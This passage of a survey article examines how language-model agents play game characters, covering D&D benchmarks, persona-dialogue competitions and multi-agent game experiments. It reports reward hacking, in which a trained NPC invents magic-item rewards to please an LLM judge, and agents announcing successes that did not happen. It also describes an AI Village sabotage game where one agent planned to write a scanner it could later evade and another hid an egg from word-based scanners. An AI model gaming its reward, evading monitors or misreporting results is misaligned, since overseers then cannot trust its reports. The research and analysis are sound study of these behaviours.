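UC San Diego's own account, *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls*, mentions paladins who began heroic speeches for no reason while stepping into the line of fire. Warlocks got dramatic about mundane situations, and goblins shouted "Heh — shiny man's gonna bleed!" The researchers don't know why the models did this, but they interpret it as an attempt to give the game some personality.

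The speech probably raises the acting score, and the step into the arrows lowers the tactical score. Neither score measures whether this paladin would have stepped out. A paladin who has sworn to protect the weak has a reason to draw fire, so the move could be the best acting in the scene. The same move would be out of character for a selfish rogue, even if he spoke like one.

The reverse case is worse because the scores could reward it. Suppose a paladin shouts "Stand behind me!" and then moves behind the wizard. The line is in character and the position is safe, so he might score well on both acting and tactics. Only someone who compared the line with the move would notice the contradiction.

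Tactical scoring also favours some personalities. Live Science reports that Claude used up spells and abilities more freely in the harder fights and got better results. Each fight stood alone, so there was little reason to save anything for later. An agent playing a miserly wizard would have scored lower by staying in character.

### What newer models do as game masters

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. The closest thing is D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters*, a site that tests late-2026 models as game masters in its own D&D engine. It runs five scripted adventures and 48 single-turn rulings three times each and grades the results with code, not an LLM judge. The table shows three of the leading models and the two with the lowest overall scores.

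| Model | Adventures finished cleanly | Combat rulings correct | Limits held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73% | 69% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 69% | 92% |

The last column covers fixed prices, equipment the player doesn't own, impossible feats and the attitudes of non-player characters. These tests resemble the gate guard's problem, since the model has to refuse a player who insists. Six of the nine ranked models passed all of them, so tests of a single refusal no longer separate the best models.

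Whole adventures still separate the models. There were only 15 runs per model, so 93% means 14 clean finishes and 53% means eight, and one more failure would lower a model's score by nearly seven points. D20 Bench's "storytelling" category counts clean finishes and doesn't grade the prose or the characters, so a game master could narrate every scene in the same flat voice and get full marks. The 2026 results show that the leading models handle the rules well, but not whether their paladins still make speeches while under attack.

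### The persona-dialogue challenge

Sony's Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge of 2025 was a competition on AIcrowd to build non-player characters. Test roles included a weapon merchant and the receptionist of an adventurers' guild. On each turn, the agent receives a persona, a description of the world, some knowledge, a list of functions and the conversation so far. In one training example, the agent plays Luna, a 57-year-old merchant in her shop on a rainy summer evening. The player greets her and hints at wanting a more reliable weapon, and the reference answer contains both her reply and the function call she should make, search_item.

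The competition had three tasks. Task 1 tested whether the agent called the right functions and used the results in its reply. Task 2 tested whether its dialogue suited the persona and the situation, without any function calls. Task 3 combined both. In one track, every team used GPT-4o-mini and could change only the prompts and the code around it. In the other, teams trained an open model that had to answer within seven seconds.

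Most of the functions look up information, such as a weapon's price or attack value, though a few, such as `equip`, change something. The typical failure is therefore that the merchant quotes a price without checking it, whereas the gate guard's was to say the gate had been opened without opening it.

AIcrowd's *Final Evaluation Process* explains how Task 1 is scored. One part of the score compares the function names, argument names and argument values with the reference. Where an exact match isn't needed, a value counts as correct if it is close enough in meaning. The other part is BLEURT, a trained measure of how close the reply is to the reference reply. The final score is the average of the two, so an entry can raise its "tool" score by wording its replies more like the reference, without making better function calls.

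People judged Task 2 and the dialogue half of Task 3 for the final results, according to AIcrowd's *Winners & Call for Paper*. Most of the scores teams report for their experiments come from the automatic scoring during the competition.

### Talking instead of acting

Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul (2025), in *Talk Less, Call Right*, found that GPT-4o-mini tended to say too much and do too little when it played these characters. In six of the 13 turns they examined from Task 1, the agent missed a needed tool call, and in five of those six it had started chatting in character before calling any tool.

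They tried to solve this with a set of rules. If the player mentions an item or a quest, the agent must attempt a matching tool call before it writes any text. It may make at most one call per turn. It must also use the exact parameter names, because a call fails if the agent writes "item_names" instead of "item_name". A separate part of the prompt controls the character's voice.

| Prompt | Task 1 (tools) | Task 2 (dialogue) |
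|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.442 | 0.597 |
| Basic description of the role | 0.451 | 0.595 |
| Role description with advice on using tools | 0.448 | 0.617 |
| Prompt rewritten by a program | 0.464 | 0.613 |
| Rules that put the call first | 0.531 | 0.611 |

The rules raised the tool score far more than anything else the team tried, and dialogue stayed about the same. So waiting for the tool call doesn't seem to have made the character's speech worse.

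The examples in the paper are less encouraging than the scores. In one, a player asks to join the Commercial Escort quest. Under the old prompt, the receptionist makes no call and says "Great! You are accepted." Under the new one, she calls check_basic_info and then says that the request is confirmed. Ruangtanusak and colleagues present this as a success, but a function with that name presumably only looks up the quest. If so, the player isn't enrolled in either version, and the failure is harder to spot under the new prompt because a call appears in the log just before the false announcement.

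In another example, a player asks how strong the Hunter's Bow is. The old version makes two calls and answers that the bow's attack is 8. The new version makes one fewer call and says the bow has attack power "well-suited for quick hunts". The new answer sounds more like a shopkeeper's, but it no longer tells the player the number.

The best prompt was also far from reliable. On the team's validation data, 30.8% of answers had exactly the right function names and 23.1% had exactly the right arguments. When one correct function or argument was enough, the figures rose to 71.4% and 64.3%. A merchant who finds the right sword but sells it under the wrong name would still score fairly well on this looser measure. The exact-match rates correspond to 4 and 3 turns out of 13, so the sample may have been tiny.

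### Characters who overact

*Deflanderization for Game Dialogue* (Buakhaw, Kerdthaisong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "flanderization" for language models' exaggeration of a character's traits. The term comes from fans of *The Simpsons*, who use it to describe Ned Flanders's change from a kind neighbour with several sides to him into little more than a religious zealot. Compared with the reference answers, GPT-4o-mini's replies were overly elaborate and dwelt on the fantasy setting when the player just wanted something done.

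One team added an instruction to speak naturally and concisely and to avoid exaggerated role-play. The tool score rose from 0.422 to 0.436 and the dialogue score from 0.598 to 0.614. Three teams reported tool scores of 0.422, 0.442 and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini before their improvements, apparently from much the same starting point, so the 0.014 gain in tool score could easily be noise.

Their best entry scored much higher, with 0.587 for tools and 0.615 for dialogue. It combined the instruction with two turns of sample dialogue and left out the description of the game world. But another version that combined the instruction with full sample dialogues, and also left out the world, scored only 0.429 for tools. Most of the difference must come from something the paper doesn't isolate.

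The experiment also doesn't test flanderization in the original sense, where a character gradually becomes a caricature, as Flanders did over several years. Buakhaw and colleagues score separate replies, so their results concern a character who overacts from the start.

#### Zara's magic items

Huang, Lian and colleagues (2025) report in *Interactive AI NPCs Powered by LLMs* that a model learned to overact. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes five replies, the program scores them, and training shifts the model towards the replies that scored above the group's average.

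For tool use, the reward was

r = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the agent's calls that are correct and R is the share of the required calls that it made. (The formula has special rules for edge cases; making no calls when none are needed earns full marks.) If the player asks for a price and the agent makes the right call plus an unnecessary one, P is 0.5, R is 1 and the reward is 0.67. For dialogue, the reward was a mark out of five from an LLM judge.

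The tool reward raised Qwen3-8B's Task 1 score from 0.49 to 0.57. The dialogue reward also rose steadily, and the judge preferred the trained model to the original in 85.4% of comparisons, but the Task 2 score went from 0.61 to 0.60.

One example shows the kind of reply the judge had been rewarding. A player asks the guild's receptionist, Zara, whether the reward for quests is money, rare items or weapons. The reference answer is that the guild pays in gold and offers no special items. In the trained model's reply, Zara's eyes twinkle, and she lays a hand on the desk and says that the reward for a dangerous quest may be a unique weapon or magic item made by the guild's artisans.

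Huang and colleagues treat this as a case of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the job better. The judge's instructions reserved the top mark for a reply that was "immersive, rich, convincingly in character", and the four criteria didn't explicitly include whether the reply was true in the game. The twinkling eyes are harmless to a player, but the player may fight a dragon for a magic item that the game won't provide.

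Overacting alone can therefore cause a gap between speech and action. The more Zara says about the guild, the more chances she has to invent something. The paladins' speeches may also come from overacting, if training has led models to write vividly to please readers, but nobody has tested that.

### Splitting the actor from the operator

Nuriyev (2025), in *Efficient Tool-Calling Multi-Expert NPC Agent for Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue*, came second in the track for trained models. The first version used one adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model, for both tool calls and conversation. The conversation got worse, though Nuriyev gives no figures. The final version divides each turn among three variants of Qwen3-14B:

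- One variant decides which functions to call. It can also choose a dummy function called reply, which means that no call is needed.
- If it chooses reply, the original model writes the character's line. This model never sees the list of functions.
- If there are real calls, the program runs them and a third variant writes the line from the results. The program blocks the markers that would let this variant start a call of its own.

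The system scored 0.632 on tools and 0.626 on the combined task in the final evaluation, and answered in about three seconds on average.

The third variant exists because the original model tended to ignore what the functions returned. When asked about a sword, it might receive the price, the attack value and a note that the sword is good for night battles, but mention only the attack value. Training a variant to use the results helped, but that variant began to answer too briefly. Nuriyev corrected this by inserting some ready-made reasoning before each reply.

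This design would prevent the gate guard from saying "It's open" when the winch has jammed, one of the failures described earlier, because his line is written after the call returns its result. But it could make another failure more likely. If the first variant wrongly chooses reply, the model that writes the line has no information about open_gate, so it can write that the guard hauls the gate open with no sign that this needed a call. Nuriyev doesn't report testing for this.

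Huang and colleagues got a good result with a simpler system. Each turn in the GPT-4o-mini track allowed only 2,000 tokens of input, so their program removed the least relevant functions and trimmed the persona, cutting hobbies before the character's role. It also repaired and merged function calls before running them. Together with refined prompts, these changes raised the tool-use score from 0.46 to 0.55 and the dialogue score from 0.58 to 0.62. Crowded prompts may cause part of the apparent conflict between acting and tool use.

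### Whether reasoning helps with game commands

Evidence from these games is mixed on whether letting a model reason before it acts helps. *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin, 2025) compares two small models on predicting a player's next action and writing it as a command for Avrae, a bot that runs D&D rules in online chat. A command names the attack and details such as the weapon and the target. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B was trained to reason, while LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct is an ordinary instruction-following model.

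They concluded that the ordinary model was good enough for the job. Changing a single sentence in the prompt could greatly alter the output.

Buakhaw and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told GPT-4o-mini to think step by step. On the training data, the share of correct function names fell from 62.2% to 53.7%, while the replies became slightly more similar to the reference text. They suspect that long reasoning obscured the important arguments. Nuriyev turned off Qwen3's reasoning because the model would otherwise have exceeded the seven-second limit.

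In the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, however, reasoning brought an agent's moves closer to its beliefs. The results may differ because finding a key in a maze takes planning, while turning "I stab the goblin" into a command mostly takes the right format. A guard must think ahead to decide whether to trust a seal, but needs only the right format to call open_gate. All of these models are small or from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

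### Does better acting cost accuracy?

Buakhaw and colleagues conclude that methods that improved role-play sometimes made function arguments worse, and vice versa. The clearest comparisons from the challenge show little of this trade-off.

| Change | Model | Tools | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to overact (Buakhaw and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.422 → 0.436 | 0.598 → 0.614 |
| Trimmed prompts and repaired calls (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.62 |
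| Rules that put the call first (Ruangtanusak and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.442 → 0.531 | 0.597 → 0.611 |
| Reinforcement learning (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.57 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.60 → 0.59 |

Every change to the prompt improved both scores. Training improved the tool score and lowered the dialogue score by a hundredth of a point, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. These results suggest that a developer can make a character's tool calls more accurate without making its role-play worse.

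The tool scores are more trustworthy than the dialogue scores, though. The dialogue scores stay between 0.58 and 0.62 whatever the teams do. Zara's reply shows that training drastically changed how the characters spoke, yet a plain receptionist and a florid one that invents rewards score about the same. The dialogue scores are therefore unlikely to reveal a trade-off.

Comparing models doesn't show whether acting and tool use conflict, either. Claude 3.5 Haiku was both the most reliable with functions and the most varied actor in the D&D fights, but a stronger model may do better at everything, which would hide a conflict between the two skills within each model.

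Two systems did show signs of a conflict between acting and tool use. In Nuriyev's first version, training a single adapter for both made the conversation worse. Buakhaw and colleagues' version of Qwen3-8B, which retrieved similar past conversations and rewrote its drafts to match them, scored 0.522 on tools but fell below the baseline on dialogue. Acting and tool use probably compete when they share the same few trained weights or the same short prompt, and much less when the design separates them.

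### What separate scores miss

Suppose an agent plays a guard for ten turns, with good lines in eight and correct tool calls in eight, so both scores are 80%. The guard gets eight turns entirely right if the bad lines and bad calls fall in the same two turns, but only six if they fall in different turns. A player would notice the difference, but the two averages are the same in both cases.

A turn with a good line and a correct call can still fail if the two don't fit together. AIcrowd introduces the challenge with a blacksmith who offers the player a discount in return for past help. The offer is a good line for a blacksmith, and looking up the sword's price is a sensible call. Both may still match the reference even if the player then pays full price.

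The reference answers are also written for a cooperative character. When a player asks Luna for a bow, the correct response is to search for one. But a merchant who distrusts elves might refuse to serve an elf, and the missing call would count as an error in the function score even if refusing was necessary to stay in character.

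## Reports from running games

Benchmarks mostly grade short scenes against answers written in advance. Builders who leave agents running for hours see behaviour those answers don't cover, such as a character that can't stop replying, or four agents that spend eleven minutes deciding which of them can spread fertiliser. Their reports are good evidence that something can happen, but weaker evidence of how often it happens or why, because builders tend to change several things at once, record the memorable scenes, and rarely rerun the same game without the changes.

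### Small worlds with assigned characters

Ian Bicking began Intra, a text adventure, at a hackathon in 2024 and described its design in 2025. The player explores a few rooms full of neurotic characters and can type anything. One of the characters is Ama, a caretaker AI who has retrieved the player's file and found no name in it.

Bicking wanted some facts that the story couldn't change, so the program tracks which room the player is in and which doors are locked. Without such a record, a model tends to allow whatever the story seems to require. If a player types "I gloat after disarming my opponent", the sentence implies that the opponent has lost a weapon, and a model continuing the story will probably treat that as true.

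Intra therefore treats what the player types as an attempt. A first prompt rewrites the input, so that "Marta and Ama get into a disagreement" becomes an attempt by the player to provoke one. A second prompt gives the model the situation, the attempt and a dice roll. Before deciding whether the attempt succeeds, the model must say whether the action is possible, whether it is trivially easy, what success and failure would look like, and how hard it is. Having already described a failure should make the model less likely to let the player succeed by default. The method resembles the structured responses that reduced echoing, since both make the model commit to something just before it writes the most important part of its output.

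Bicking avoided tool calls, partly so that the game could run on cheap models, many of which handled tools badly. Bicking also suspected that models lose some of their wider intelligence when they use a tool, but expected this to change within a year. Nuriyev had trouble using a single adapter for both tools and talk, which somewhat supports Bicking's suspicion.

In Intra, the model writes ordinary text with tags in it. One tag marks a line of dialogue and identifies its speaker and listener. Another removes the restriction on a room when the program reads it. This tag does the same job as a tool call, so a model could still describe the door opening but leave the tag out. Bicking doesn't report how often that happened.

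Most actions in Intra change no formal state. If a player smashes a vase and no rule covers vases, the outcome is just text added to the history, and the vase stays broken only as long as later prompts include that text and the model takes it into account. The model's inventions have the same weakness. If it mentions a mysterious sound behind a door, it generates the source of the sound only when somebody opens the door, like the chatbot that plays 20 questions without choosing an object.

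Filtering the record of events before each character's turn is the simplest part of the design and may be the most useful for keeping characters in role. The program gives a character only what happened in the same room, minus any private exchange between two others, and no one else receives the character's thoughts. If a secret isn't in the model's input, the model doesn't have to role-play ignorance of it. Bicking found that characters who walked into a scene confused were often more fun than well-informed ones.

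A model asked for a character's response always gives one, even when nothing is worth saying. Conversation at lunch in Intra becomes unmanageable because every character in the complex takes a turn. Constant replies also break persona, since a character who is supposed to be sulking will answer anyway. Bicking suggested letting at most three characters respond before the player's next turn, but shelved the project without testing the idea. Intra's characters also can't attempt actions as the player can, so the game provides little evidence of whether they would do what they say.

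#### Tool calls in a multiplayer game

The developer neph1 built a role-playing game around tool calls and described it in *LLM agent experiment with a purpose-built RPG and tool calls* (2025). In an earlier game, which ran on versions of Llama 2, characters with a fixed set of actions got stuck in loops, ignored their prompts and produced commands the program couldn't read. The new game sends each agent a text description of its surroundings and accepts tool calls in return. To save money, neph1 limited the main decision to once every 15 seconds. Between decisions, ordinary game code handles fighting, following and long journeys.

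The function calls worked with Mistral Medium but not with Mistral Small, which didn't recognise them. An agent with a quest to collect herbs noticed a clover leaf, said that picking it up would advance its objective, and called pick_up with the right item. The agent could also move and interact in one turn.

But the agent was dull. It repeated whatever its recent memories showed it doing, and it slipped into what neph1 calls "assistant mode", talking about things that might need assistance. Its character description was only a couple of lines long. neph1 thought a longer one might make the agent less dry and a planning stage might reduce the repetition, but neither existed yet. Switching from free-form commands to tool calls seems to have fixed the commands, though the newer model must have helped, but the agent's personality was still a problem. For example, the line about the clover matches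 the action exactly but reads like a progress report.

#### Characters in a file

A MOO is a shared text world that players can extend while they are in it. *Running Your First Autonomous Agent*, moo-agent's tutorial for one such system, shows how to define an agent's character in a file called SOUL.md, with sections for its name, mission and persona. The same file holds reflexes, which are responses the program triggers without calling the model. For example, if somebody types "hello greeter", the greeter says "Hello there! Welcome to the world."

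A reflex can't drift, mention its prompt or start acting like an assistant. It also doesn't adapt to context, so a thief who says "hello greeter, I've just robbed the bank" gets the same welcome as anyone else. Reflexes probably suit lines that a character should say identically every time, such as a few of the gate guard's.

The agent can add its own rules and notes to a second file. If the character develops bad habits, an operator can restore it by deleting that file, which erases what the agent has learned but leaves the written character intact. MicroVerse also pairs a fixed profile with an editable one.

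The documentation contains little about what went wrong, though some of the design looks like a response to problems. Five agents take turns building rooms, furniture and other contents. A sixth, the foreman, passes a token between them, and only the agent holding it may act. If a worker is silent for five minutes, the program has the foreman resend the message. According to the tutorial, an ordinary timer tracks the delay rather than a model. The agent that builds rooms has a single function that creates a room, moves the agent into it and connects the exits both ways, so the agent can't announce a new room but leave out the way back.

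Two other agents, Cliff and Newman, exist to test the mail system. Cliff is a pompous know-it-all and Newman an "aggrieved visionary", and they write to each other indefinitely. Each time one of them runs, it reads its mail, writes exactly one letter and stops. The developers gave them personalities because varied letters expose more formatting bugs than uniform test data. Nobody seems to have checked whether the agents keep these personalities over a thousand letters, though the mailboxes would be an unusually good record of persona drift.

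#### Stand-ins at the Dungeons & Dragons table

*Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting* (Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara, 2025) describes agents meant to replace a human player who misses a session. The agents used Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for simulating social interaction, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Before acting, each agent answered three questions: what kind of situation it was in, what kind of person it was, and what such a person would do in that situation.

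In the first adventure, a brewer hires three adventurers to clear rats out of a cellar. The researchers edited the prompts to stop agents from bringing up real places and modern technology, imagining they were somewhere other than the brewery, and adding characters who didn't advance the story. Later prompts listed everyone in the building, stated the brewer was the only non-player character, and gave the players and the game master separate information.

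The researchers labelled the transcripts by hand and averaged the middle half of the runs. Actions that fitted the story rose from 3.1 to 6.1 per run for the first player and from 0.25 to 7.4 for the third. The researchers then ran the finished prompt ten times without further edits. The first player took 3 disruptive actions per run, up from 2.25 under the original prompt, but it also took more actions overall, so the disruptive share fell from roughly 42% to 30%.

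The comparison can't show which edit helped, because the researchers made several at once. One edit also makes it unclear what the score means for role-play. Each character originally had a personal goal, and two of the three goals concerned people or enemies unrelated to the rats. The researchers replaced these with a shared goal of working together on the brewer's task. Agents with no private aims stick closer to the plot, which Joshi and colleagues suggest is one reason for the improvement. The change made the party more useful to the brewery, but it also removed part of the character each player had written.

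### One decision for speech and action

Unlike these four designs, the PIANO architecture (parallel information aggregation via neural orchestration) directly addresses the problem of agents that say one thing and do another. The company Altera used it in Project Sid, which ran in Minecraft in 2024 with groups of ten to more than a thousand agents.

Altera wanted its agents to hold conversations in real time while they dug, built and planned. A single loop is too slow for that, because a character that stops to plan also stops talking. The PIANO architecture therefore runs several modules at once, including memory, goals, social awareness, speech and physical skills, each at its own speed. But if the speech and skill modules process the situation separately, the agent's words and actions may conflict. For example, a guard may say "Nobody gets in tonight" while opening the gate.

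PIANO is designed to keep an agent's speech and actions consistent by passing decisions through a bottleneck. A module called the cognitive controller receives a condensed selection of information from the other modules, makes one high-level decision and broadcasts it. The speech module then writes a line to fit the decision, and the skill module carries it out. Another module compares an action's expected result with its actual result, so that the agent can notice failures such as a jammed winch.

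The controller prevents contradictions caused by deciding speech and action separately, but other causes remain. It can still make a bad decision, which was the more common fault in the poker experiment. It also has to handle deliberate lies. Suppose the guard spots a forged seal and the controller broadcasts "warn the captain". A speech module that faithfully expresses this decision will tell the merchant where the guard is going. The decision therefore has to include a cover story, such as "warn the captain, and say you are fetching the key".

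Project Sid's main results concern whether the agents took up different jobs, followed and changed tax rules, and spread a religion. Those results depend on many things besides the controller, so they are weak evidence that it makes agents' actions match what they say.

### Games with hidden roles

In Blood on the Clocktower, a game related to Werewolf, the good players are the majority and try to find the evil players among them. One builder had Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus play it, using tool calls to send messages and nominate players for execution. Each player also kept private notes and updated them every night. The builder then read a few dozen games.

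The logs record private reasoning alongside public statements, which makes deliberate lies easy to recognise. In one game, two evil players played their roles well by deceiving the group. The Demon privately conceded that another player had correctly identified it, then told the group that this player's information was impossible. The other evil player voted against the Demon's nomination, which looked like independence, but its private reason was to keep some distance from a teammate who was attracting suspicion.

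The evil players stayed in role in what they said, though they were poor teammates and failed to do much of what their roles were for. They know who their teammates are, and the Demon also learns three good characters that nobody holds, which its helpers could safely claim to be. The builder saw no Demon share these characters until advice to do so was added to the prompt. The teams followed the other specific suggestions in the prompt too, but did nothing beyond them. The Spy, who learns every player's character, wrote this information in its notes and told nobody.

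False claims about the rules also spread. A player on the good team wrongly announced that one character's information is always true in a certain case. Three teammates repeated the claim as a reason to execute someone, and they accepted it without question in their private reasoning. The player they executed happened to be the Demon, so they won, and the mistake would not show up in a log of wins and losses.

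Dead players in this game may still talk, but agents kept arguing about whether a dead player could really have sent a message, however firmly the builder explained the rule in the prompt. When the builder changed "dead player" to "ghost player", the agents became much more accepting. To an observer, the arguments would have looked like agents dropping their characters to dispute the rules, but the word "dead" apparently caused them. Few of these reports isolate the effect of a change so clearly, though the builder did not count arguments before and after.

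#### Saboteurs in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public project in which agents from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer and memory. In March 2026, its organisers asked 12 agents to build a turn-based role-playing game together. Every day each agent secretly rolled a die, and whoever rolled a 1 had to slip a reference to an egg into the game without being caught. The others could call meetings and vote a suspect out for the day.

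Several saboteurs failed, in different ways. GPT-5.1 planned to write the team's egg scanner so that it could evade the scanner later, but never sabotaged anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the role and called this ethical, although it was also worried about being voted out. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat. A score that counted only eggs would not distinguish GPT-5.1, which accepted the role but didn't act on it, from Sonnet, which rejected it. Sonnet accepted the role without hesitation on a later day, so its objection wasn't a stable principle.

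In one game, DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 had hidden an egg in the blank spaces of a sound file. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologized, although it had never been a saboteur. A reader of the logs found that the file was unusual, at 97 kilobytes and 92% spaces. Another agent had also been asking in the chat for somebody to investigate it. So DeepSeek had a reason to look, even though there was no egg. GPT-5's apology resembles an assistant placating a dissatisfied customer more than a player defending its innocence, but nobody reran the scene to see whether a firmer instruction would have changed it.

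Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got an egg past the other players on their second try. Opus drew its egg as a shape, which scanners that searched for words could not detect. These results are weak evidence for ranking the models, because the dice never selected Gemini 3.1 or GPT-5.2 as saboteur, and later saboteurs could learn from earlier failures.

In the Village, an error can also outlast the conversation in which it began, because agents write notes for one another and for their own later sessions. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* warns that other agents can pick up one agent's hallucination, document it and base decisions on it. GPT-5.4 similarly wrote that staleness in notes "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later". If the guard's agent wrongly records that the gate is open, the next guard on duty may never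 check. In a game, unlike in an office with shared documents, the harness can check such a note against the game state before anyone reads it.

### Large worlds with little character

The biggest recent experiments give agents a name and a goal but hardly any personality. In *Agents in Games* (2026), the start-up investor Y Combinator describes several that it ran with Olam Labs, which builds environments for testing agents. In Civ50, 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in a Minecraft survival world with the goal "Build a thriving civilization." They could move, dig, craft, run scripts, send direct messages and write files on a shared machine.

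The agents stripped nearly all the trees near the starting point within 90 seconds. Ada became the leader, apparently because her name came first in the directory, and others began to ask for her approval. Monsters came out at nightfall, and 22 of the run's 34 deaths happened that first night. One victim, Vera, had just killed a zombie and a skeleton and was taking fertiliser made from the skeleton's bones to the farm. She reported that the farm was overrun, and then a spider killed her.

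After that, the agents stayed in shelters and rationed food. Ines kept the list and answered requests in messages like this one to Lorcan: "APPROVED reserve cooked_cod1 from farm chest1576,63,1488 for you food3." After the third night, Ada told the colony: "Idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks." The agents sent about 5,900 messages in all. According to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), four agents spent 11 minutes deciding who alone should apply bone meal, a fertiliser, to one wheat field.

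This shows how these agents write when a character consists of only a name and a job. Ada and Ines both sound like a warehouse system. That doesn't count as a persona break, because neither agent was given a persona. Anyone who wanted a village with a pompous mayor and a stingy cook would have had to specify those traits, then check that they lasted through three hours of messages about cod.

Some of the bureaucracy was sensible. Ada's rules for the food line include "Confirm actual recipient inventory and eating before marking served," and she warned that the record of who had picked up an item was not enough. The agents worked out for themselves that a message saying somebody had eaten didn't prove it, and they set up a check against the game state. They may not have carried out that check every time.

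#### Why the colony hid

Y Combinator attributes the agents' caution to the deaths of the first night, but notes that agents who died came back and lost only the gear they were carrying. Under the rules, death was therefore only a minor setback for the 50 agents. They may have been treating it the way people in stories do. A shared file also recorded each death in a brief line, which perhaps made the dangers hard to forget.

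Ada's own memo instead gives the workforce's hunger as the reason to stop optional digging and distant scouting. Resting saves food in Minecraft, so some of what looks like fear may have been thrift. By the game's standard rules, though, a player who dies returns fully fed, so hunger wasn't much of a threat to the colony either. One run can't separate these explanations. A second colony with plenty of food and the same monsters would help, and so would one whose agents had been told plainly what they would lose by dying.

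The distinction matters for role-play because either habit could override a character. If agents hide whenever their notes mention danger, a reckless knight will hide in the shelter with everyone else. He may still make brave speeches there, and a reader would have to compare his lines with his calls to see the gap between speech and action.

#### Teams with a style

The same series included matches between models. In Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which each team guards its own bed and tries to destroy the enemy's, ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents. 快科技 reports that the GPT team attacked more and used more complex tactics, while the Claude team favoured defence. When a fault in the tools stopped agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents diagnosed it and shared a workaround with their team. Some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks couldn't be broken and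 gave up.

Those Claude agents gave up because they mistook a fault in the harness for a fact about the world. A character in a game could make the same mistake. If the guard's open_gate call fails because of a bug, the guard might say, "This gate hasn't moved in years." That line suits the character, so only someone reading the log could tell that there was a bug.

In Mindustry, a strategy game about building factories and defences, teams of 50 GPT agents and 50 Claude agents played each other seven times, and GPT won six. The researchers compared the GPT side to a swarm of bees, with finely divided tasks and constant messages, and thought the Claude side behaved more as if it had one leader and reached agreement fairly democratically. Seven matches are few, and if the two sides were equally good, one of them would still win at least six about one time in eight. The difference in style is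 more relevant here than the score, because nobody assigned it. A developer who casts one model as a cautious garrison and another as raiders could easily mistake the models' own habits for successful role-play. Swapping the roles would show whether the behaviour came from the role or the model.

SpaceMolt, an online space game that opened to AI agents in early 2026, comes closer to assigning roles. Each agent joins an empire suited to a way of playing, such as mining, exploration or piracy, then acts by sending commands to the server while people watch. These roles are simple, but it is easy to check whether an agent's actions fit them. For example, an agent playing a pirate might talk about plunder in the chat but spend the week hauling ore. Someone who read only the chat might think it was playing well, but the server's records would show that it had abandoned the role.

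### Skill without a persona

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that finished Minecraft in October 2026. Their only objective was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final monster, in a randomly generated world. They acted by writing short JavaScript programs, which a standard library turned into movements, and they received text in return. Nobody gave them roles or a strategy. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, using 2,783 programs.

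The agents divided up the work within the first 15 minutes and recovered one another's belongings after deaths. To find the underground stronghold that holds the dragon's portal, one agent threw two magical eyes from different places, recorded the directions in which they flew, and calculated where the lines crossed, with an error of 43 metres. By contrast, the 2024 models in *Setting the DC* had trouble acting on the result of a single check during ten-turn fights. Operating a game's interface is no longer the main limit for the best current agents.

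Faldor and colleagues describe one run, in which 22% of programs ended in an error. The difficulty was set to Easy, and the library gave agents information about blocks behind solid rock and access to the dragon's internal state. These conditions made the game easier, but a game studio building characters could provide the same kind of interface.

The contrast with Civ50 is striking, especially in how the two groups treated death. The rates below are calculated from the published totals.

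| | Civ50 | Gemini team |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50 GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 Gemini 4 Argon |
| Goal | Build a thriving civilization | Defeat the Ender Dragon |
| Length | 3 hours | 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Messages per agent per hour | 39 | 2 |
| Deaths per agent per hour | 0.2 | 5.6 |

The Gemini agents even died on purpose when the dragon got stuck. All four jumped into the void within six minutes so that the dragon's world, once empty, would unload and reset. The difference between the two groups needn't come from the models. One group had a monster to kill and the other had a society to look after, and the runs also differed in harness, size and difficulty. The two runs do show that neither attitude to death is built into agents in general. A character's courage or fear may depend on the goal and the notes at least as much as on the persona.

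Two of the dragon hunters' messages also clearly contradicted the game state. One agent, auratian, announced a success that had not happened, because it had written the message in advance as part of a program that sent it without checking the outcome. Two minutes later, auratian explained that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". Another agent, janesick, burned to death while carrying twelve blaze powder, an ingredient for the magical eyes, and one second later reported coming back with it. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

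So agents that act through programs can announce success before an action fails as well as after it. The fix is fairly simple, since the program only needs to check the result before choosing what the agent says. This team's instructions also asked agents to verify results and report honestly, and a fifth agent, the Observer, checked the players' claims against the record before reporting them.

Nobody had assigned auratian a character, so its correction was exactly right. If the gate guard told the merchant that his own last remark had been an unguarded script branch, he would correct the facts but break character. A guard has to take back the false claim as a guard would, perhaps with "I said it was open. It isn't. Stand back." The Gemini run gives good reason to think that a current agent could notice the mistake, but the agent in that run never had to correct one in character.

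## What a sound evaluation has to measure

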